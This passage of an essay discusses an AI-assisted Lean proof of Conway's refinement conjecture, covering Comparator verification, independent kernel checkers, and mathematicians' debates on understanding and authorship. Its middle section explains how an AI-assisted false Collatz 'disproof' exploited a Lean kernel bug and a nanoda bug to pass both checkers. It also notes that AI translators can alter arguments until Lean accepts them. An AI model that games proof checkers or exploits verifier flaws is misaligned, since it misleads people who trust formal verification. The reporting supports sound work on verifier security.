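The guide recommends Comparator for such cases. The tool needs two inputs, a trusted file with the theorem statement (the challenge) and the proposed proof. It builds the proof in a sandbox and exports the proof term as plain data. It then runs the exported proof through the kernel outside the sandbox, where the project's code can no longer interfere, and checks that it proves the theorem in the challenge. Redefined notation or hidden assumptions in the proof files would show up as a difference between the two statements.

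Palomar uses the same division. In its template for authors, a small file named `Challenge.lean` contains the statement for people to read, `Solution.lean` connects it to the finished proof, and a settings file specifies what Comparator should compare. Since Abramov's entry passed, readers do not have to search the rest of his code for tricks with notation or for added axioms. In particular, the code has to include a proof of any result it uses from the 2024 paper.

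In a registry, however, the person who wrote the proof also supplies the challenge. Comparator can confirm that the proof matches the challenge, but it can't check whether the challenge correctly states Conway's conjecture. Abramov's reviewers checked this, provided the statement they read is the one in the Palomar entry. Both statements are public, so anyone can compare them.

The check also does not cover any ordinary-language explanation that accompanies a Lean proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the written proof and the Lean proof OpenAI published for its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem do not correspond. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the translation may quietly repair or avoid a gap that remains in the written version. The paper also shows that faithfully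 resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

If the formal statement correctly expresses the refinement conjecture, the Lean proof establishes it without relying on any explanation in English. But the Lean check does not show that an English description of how the proof works, whether by Abramov or a model, is accurate.

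### Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it, but it did not disprove the conjecture. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

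The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which had reminded Abramov of Conway's step-by-step construction. Some definitions of these types are nested. A tree, for example, may consist of a node and a list of smaller trees, so the definition of "tree" refers to itself inside the definition of "list". The kernel rewrites a nested definition as a simpler auxiliary one and checks that. Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of the data uses. The rewriting removed these parameters, and the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. A malformed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

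Nanoda did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug meant it failed to verify a type name when a proof extracted one component from a structure. Kumar's proof passed both checkers because the expression in the place the kernel skipped was one that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but the copy of nanoda that accepted the disproof was a week old and lacked the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

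On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Within an hour the developers had a correction that makes the kernel check the parameters it had skipped, and they released a corrected version of Lean the same day. They also added the exploit to their tests.

The bug arose because the kernel failed to carry out a check that Lean's logic requires. An author could not have triggered it by accident, because the elaborator catches malformed expressions of this kind in ordinary code. Exploiting it took metaprogramming (code that writes other Lean code) to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls the idea misguided, since an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He argues that the kernel has to reject bad definitions regardless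 of where they come from. His argument is convincing, because Lean is designed so that its safety depends only on the kernel, and relying on a restriction elsewhere would mean having to trust other parts of Lean too.

The release notes of Lean (2026) state that the bug could be exploited even with Comparator alone in use, because the malformed definition survives the export. Comparator was safe from another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found that summer with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July, exploiting that bug required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, whereas Comparator runs the kernel outside the sandbox.

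Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz case, points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

### What independent checkers add

An independent checker is a second program that implements the kernel's rules and reads the same proof term. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. When two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, so comparing them exposes errors that testing a single program might miss. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that ordinary testing is not enough, since soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in places nobody tested because the developer had not thought of the error.

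The Collatz case does not refute this approach, because getting two checkers to accept the same false proof took two different bugs and a proof that combined them. After the incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more bugs, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. He concludes that users need current versions of both programs.

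Agreement between checkers is also stronger evidence when their programmers worked independently. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported the kernel's code for inductive types, so agreement between the two on this point was weak evidence. Nanoda's author had written his own code for inductive types. Carneiro's larger aim is to prove in Lean that the kernel correctly implements Lean's logic. That proof does not cover inductive types yet, and de Moura expects that completing it would have revealed the bug.

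Lean's guide lists some assumptions that remain even with Comparator and several checkers. Lean's logic has to be sound, Comparator and its sandbox have to work, no bug may affect all the checkers, and the statement in the challenge must not mislead its readers. For the Riemann hypothesis, Xataka reports that all the kernels accepted the proof and that nanoda needed 28 minutes with 80 parallel threads.

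Less is recorded about the checks on Abramov's proof. The pass at Palomar is evidence that Lean's kernel accepts the proof, but does not by itself show that nanoda does, because the instructions for Lean's *Comparator* describe nanoda as optional. De Moura writes that the public web version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default. Palomar's entry dates from more than five weeks after the Collatz fix, so a corrected kernel probably checked the proof, but this is not certain because each Lean project specifies which version of Lean it uses. Running current versions of the kernel and nanoda on the repository would settle both points, and if nanoda can check 17 million lines in half an hour, computing time should not be an obstacle.

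A hidden exploit is unlikely in any case. The model would have had to discover an unknown bug and use it in a project about surreal numbers without Abramov noticing. An exploit like the one in the Collatz case consists of unusual code that builds definitions and passes them directly to the kernel. An experienced programmer like Abramov could search the repository for such code even though he could not judge the mathematics.

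## Proving a theorem without understanding it

Abramov called it "rather absurd" to solve a problem without understanding its substance, and he put the word "solving" in quotation marks. He did understand the conjecture's statement, and his post explains refinement correctly. His rule for spotting omnific integers is slightly wrong, but this does not affect the Lean proof, which relies on a formal definition instead. He could not follow the argument, however, so he knew that the conjecture is true without knowing why.

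Mathematicians are often in the same position. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that they routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. But each part of that proof had a human author who understood it. No mathematician had independently verified Abramov's proof when he published it, so it is possible that nobody understood any of the hard parts.

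### What counts as vibing

Vibing a proof, like the vibe coding it is named after, means prompting an AI without following what it produces. Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding", has since moved on to "agentic engineering", which involves much more checking, according to TechCentral.ie. Someone who vibe-codes an app can use it and notice when a button does nothing, but a theorem about omnific integers can't be tried out that way, so the person depends on Lean to find errors.

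A person who knows Lean but doesn't understand the mathematics can still direct a proof. A model can split the theorem into smaller statements and mark the missing proofs with `sorry`. The person can count these gaps, notice when the model returns to an approach it gave up the day before, and tell it to carry on or start again. But they can't tell whether the last gap is a routine calculation or the entire difficulty of the conjecture.

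A single request involves no such direction. Abramov began with plain requests, and his project became vibing only when those failed and he kept going.

An expert directing a model can reject an approach for mathematical reasons. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for a year before OpenAI announced its solution. They used AI heavily, including OpenAI's Codex, but they understood the mathematics and built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

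Formalising a known proof is different again, because the argument already exists. *Embracing AI and Formalization* (Alper, 2025) defines formalisation as translating a proof into a language that a computer can check, and autoformalisation as automating the translation. For example, Anthropic's models took 11 days to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard wrote that mathematically this work "tells us essentially nothing", since he had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem (quoted in a Hacker News thread, jlebar, 2026). Abramov's proof, by contrast, settled an open question.

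The wording of someone's prompts isn't enough to show whether they are vibing. After skybrian posted an excerpt from Buzzard's essay *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* on the forum Tildes, readers discussed another result, a disproof of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture in graph theory. One reader joked that the prompts amounted to asking for a breakthrough and then telling the model to try harder. But the mathematician who announced the disproof had spent many weeks on the problem himself, so he was well placed to judge the answer.

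It is less clear whether Liam Price was vibing. He solved problem 1196, one of more than 1,000 that Paul Erdős left behind, many of them easy to state, according to Daily Maverick's *What does the world's greatest living mathematician think of AI?* (2026). Monash Lens calls him an amateur and gives his proof as an example of how AI models combine ideas from different areas of mathematics. "Amateur" describes his training and career, not how well he understood the proof. Whether he was vibing depends on whether he worked through the argument until he could explain it or only passed it on.

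Experts can also rely on proofs they haven't read. In July 2026 a contact named Akhil sent Buzzard a 12-page document in which OpenAI's model Sol answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with four members, combining four copies of any member gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether a similar rule holds for group schemes, which are groups described by polynomial equations. Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for which the rule fails. Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version, which Anthropic's model Fable produced within four hours. He then checked in less than five minutes that the statement was right and the proof compiled.

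At that moment Buzzard knew no more about why the answer was right than Abramov knew about refinement. But Buzzard could judge the statement himself, while Abramov had to ask other people. Buzzard had also once spent a week on the question, so he could probably have worked through the 12 pages.

### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, a week before Abramov's post, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within days. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies treating those problems as a benchmark, because they consider solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

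They also explain that the proxy used to work because nobody could solve a famous problem without new insights. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified the solution until, ideally, it reached a textbook. A machine can produce a solution without anyone going through this process. In a post of 10 September 2026, Tao called it a "polite fiction" that mathematicians work only towards serious goals such as solving a designated problem. In practice they also played with ideas along the way, and he thinks that AI tools without expert supervision have no incentive to do so.

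The declaration is aimed at companies, but its argument also applies to Abramov's theorem. If mathematics aims at understanding, and a solved problem is only a proxy for it, then a proof that nobody has read solves the problem without adding to understanding. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, takes nearly this view in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), where he calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, he argues, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully.

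According to TechCentral.ie, Tao has compared the automated mining of open problems to digging treasure out of an archaeological site with an excavator, which may recover the treasure but destroys the context that gave it meaning. He also suggested that mathematicians might declare some problems off-limits to AI, much as people agree not to reveal the ending of a film.

The history of the refinement conjecture supports the comparison. Berarducci's order-value, Pitteloud's division argument and L'Innocente and Mantova's factorisation theorem all came from attempts to prove Conway's two conjectures, and they are useful well beyond them. If a machine had produced an unreadable proof of refinement in 1977, mathematicians would have had less reason to develop these tools. By 2026, however, they had been working on the problem for half a century, so Abramov's proof reduced only the incentive to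 look for tools they had not yet found.

The comparison is also too harsh in one respect. An excavator ruins the site for everyone, but a Lean proof leaves the earlier papers intact, and anyone can still look for a better argument. The proof does make people less motivated to look for one. A doctoral student is less likely to spend three years on a question that already has an answer, even if nobody understands the answer.

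### Whether understanding is the only aim

The medallists' view has a long tradition. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (June 2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University likewise says the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who want to solve problems and see understanding as the means to those who want to understand and see problems as the means. He doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

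Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and did not sign either, is near the problem-solving end. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

Gowers is right that understanding is not everyone's main motive, but this does little to defend vibed proofs, because a person who loves solving hard problems gets no more out of a machine's solution than a person who loves understanding them. Tsimerman himself worries that the field is in jeopardy. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, as saying that being airdropped on the summit of Mount Everest is very different from climbing it. The comparison would fit Abramov's month if he had wanted to become a mathematician, but he wanted to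 find out whether a beginner could prove the theorem at all.

Gowers also gives an example of what people gain from failed attempts. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes and then the differences between those differences:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He noticed that for nth powers this always ends in a constant row of n!, which is 6 for cubes. It brought him no closer to Fermat's theorem, but he later understood the theory of differences much better than he would have otherwise.

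Nguyen defends the value of truth itself, arguing that if mathematics has value in discovering what is true whether or not anyone understands it, people should welcome machines that discover more of it. He compares this with GPS, which lets anyone find their position without the skills that navigators once needed. The comparison suits results that people want to apply, since a sailor needs the ship's position however it is found. But hardly anyone needs to know whether omnific integers have refinement except the people who study them, and most of those people would also like to know why.

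### What a bare answer is good for

Even so, the theorem has some uses that don't require studying Abramov's proof. Mathematicians no longer need to search for a counterexample to the refinement conjecture. Anyone who shows that an omnific integer is irreducible now also knows that it is prime. Together with earlier work, the theorem also settles several open questions about power series.

Such proofs do require people who understand the surrounding subject. The conjecture was worth settling because Conway had asked a good question and others had worked out what would follow from an answer. Cohn argues that people need this understanding to know what to ask for, and that a non-mathematician is unlikely to pose the question whose answer would help most. Abramov avoided this problem by using an expert's question. But if vibing became the main way of proving theorems, it would use up questions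 like Conway's without training people to ask new ones.

Tao fears this. In another post, Tao (2026) compares mathematics to a coastal country with too little drinking water, because anyone can invent endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but very few of them teach anybody anything.

Mathematicians also helped make solved problems so important. In the second of the two responses in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he writes that universities have long judged researchers by their lists of papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what the institutions reward. This is a good criticism of the institutions, but it doesn't weaken the medallists' argument, because a poor measure becomes more harmful when somebody finds an easy way to score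 well on it.

### Learning from an unread proof

An unread proof can supply more than an answer because somebody can read it later, so the objection is weakest where it claims otherwise. Even Tao has suggested that computers could generate libraries of rough proofs for people to refine, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Mathematicians substantially improved on OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture within weeks.

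A Lean proof has some advantages for such a reader. Every intermediate statement is exact, and the reader can see which earlier statements each step uses. The reader could also weaken an assumption, such as the condition on the constant term of an omnific integer, and see where the proof breaks. In the Hacker News thread about Fermat's Last Theorem, the user fspeech linked to a tutorial based on Anthropic's code and said it would have been hard to write without an outline of the proof.

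The work can be unpleasant, though. Cohn finds that AI often produces messy, poorly motivated arguments full of unnecessary complications, even when they contain new ideas. People write such drafts too, but usually clean them up before publishing. Mathematicians had similar complaints about the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. One paper describes a three-dimensional tile that fills space only in patterns that never repeat. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found new ideas in it but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read". Daniel Litt suggested treating the papers as raw data.

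"Raw data" also describes Abramov's proof well. How much it helps mathematicians understand the result depends on whether anyone reads it, and Cohn notes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. He expects this to change, perhaps quickly. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, has already announced changes to draw more attention to why the results are true.

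### Outsiders and neglected questions

Another defence of vibing is that outsiders can take up questions that experts have no time for. Cohn himself writes that many open problems are questions nobody has tried to answer. After Grothendieck's question was answered, one of Buzzard's colleagues at Imperial College London said that such an easy counterexample only showed that people had not spent enough time on the problem. Buzzard, who had spent that week on it, thought his colleague was in denial.

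Proving a theorem without understanding it does little harm when the question is neglected, since nobody else was about to work on it. The refinement conjecture does not fit this description very well. Few people worked on it, but Claude recommended it because L'Innocente and Mantova had just made a major advance. A beginner who asks a model for a promising problem will tend to get one on which specialists have just made progress.

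Tao (2026) warned on 8 September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can prompt a massive AI effort to solve it first. Researchers may then stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. There is no sign that Abramov beat anyone to a proof, but specialists might reasonably hesitate to publish the next reduction of this kind.

### Reusing the code

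A Lean proof can also be useful as code if later projects can build on its definitions and theorems. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided Sol to a complete formalisation of the unit distance counterexample. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while Mathlib's contributors had taken nine years to write 2.3 million. Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, found the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent". But it contained proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory, a branch of number theory whose formalisation had seemed like a fantasy to him a year earlier.

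He was more positive in September about Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon", because the proof has many layers, with later ones resting on earlier ones. This shows that AI can build on its own code within a project. Adding the code to a shared library is harder, because the library needs a single definition of each concept, general enough for uses its author didn't foresee, and people have to maintain the library for years. Buzzard is still adding the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, although Anthropic's code already proves the theorem he was working towards. He also still plans to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which he doubts Anthropic will do.

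Small, self-contained results are easier to share. The Lean file for the answer to Grothendieck's question has 1,076 lines, and its statement uses only concepts that Mathlib already had. At Buzzard's suggestion, Akhil submitted it to the library.

Abramov's theorem lies somewhere in between. Other Lean users were already developing the theory of surreal numbers in a separate repository. Anyone who wanted to combine his work with theirs would have to show that the two sets of definitions agree, or rewrite one of them. The most reusable parts are probably the general facts about power series that the proof uses. If these include L'Innocente and Mantova's factorisation theorem, a good Lean version of it could be more useful to other projects than the final result.

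### Credit and authorship

Abramov is careful to write that he "obtained" a proof. He chose the field, supplied the tokens and gave up a month of his free time. It is less clear how much credit each contribution deserves.

Tao considers identifying a promising problem to be the scarce resource in mathematics now. By that standard, Abramov deserves only a small share of the credit for choosing this one. Conway posed the problem, L'Innocente and Mantova narrowed it, Claude picked it out, and Abramov accepted it because of an anniversary. Abramov made a better decision himself when he insisted on a concise Lean statement.

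Someone has to pay for the computation, but mathematicians usually thank funders rather than list them as authors. The cost also raises a question of fairness. In The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, doubts whether ordinary academics will have access to systems like those on which companies spend millions of dollars. Abramov's example is mildly encouraging, because he made his attempt without a company's budget.

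Abramov deserves more credit for his persistence. Many people would have stopped when the plain requests failed, but he decided the problem was worth another week, even though he couldn't judge how close the model was to a proof. That is credit for running the project, not for the mathematical ideas.

Mathematicians had begun writing rules for such cases before Abramov started. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for "humans within the mathematical community". Under its rules, authors should disclose their tools, try to find and credit the work that made a result possible, and answer for the correctness of everything they publish.

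Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the Leiden Declaration, but he wrote in a comment beside his signature on the declaration's website that its rule allowing only human authors is already unrealistic.

The rule is hard to apply to a vibed proof because authorship combines credit with responsibility. Naming an AI model as an author would accurately show where many of the ideas came from. But a model can't be held responsible for an error years later, so a person or a company still has to take responsibility. Naming only Abramov would solve that problem but suggest that he had thought of the argument himself.

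Neither choice does much for the people whose earlier work a model used. Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly, but not the results behind those. Later papers that cite the refinement theorem may therefore leave out L'Innocente and Mantova, and such names will disappear from citations faster as AI produces more proofs. Grigori Perelman was unusually generous in 2010, when he turned down a million-dollar prize, saying that Richard Hamilton had contributed no less than he had.

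Abramov meets several of the Leiden standards. He discloses his use of AI, links to the transcript of the session in which Claude chose the problem, names the work it relied on, and invites readers to refute the result. The standards also welcome contributors from other fields. But they call for mathematical results to appear in peer-reviewed publications, with blog posts only in a supporting role, and suggest that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that AI produces. To provide such a description, Abramov would need to learn the mathematics or find a co-author who has read the proof.
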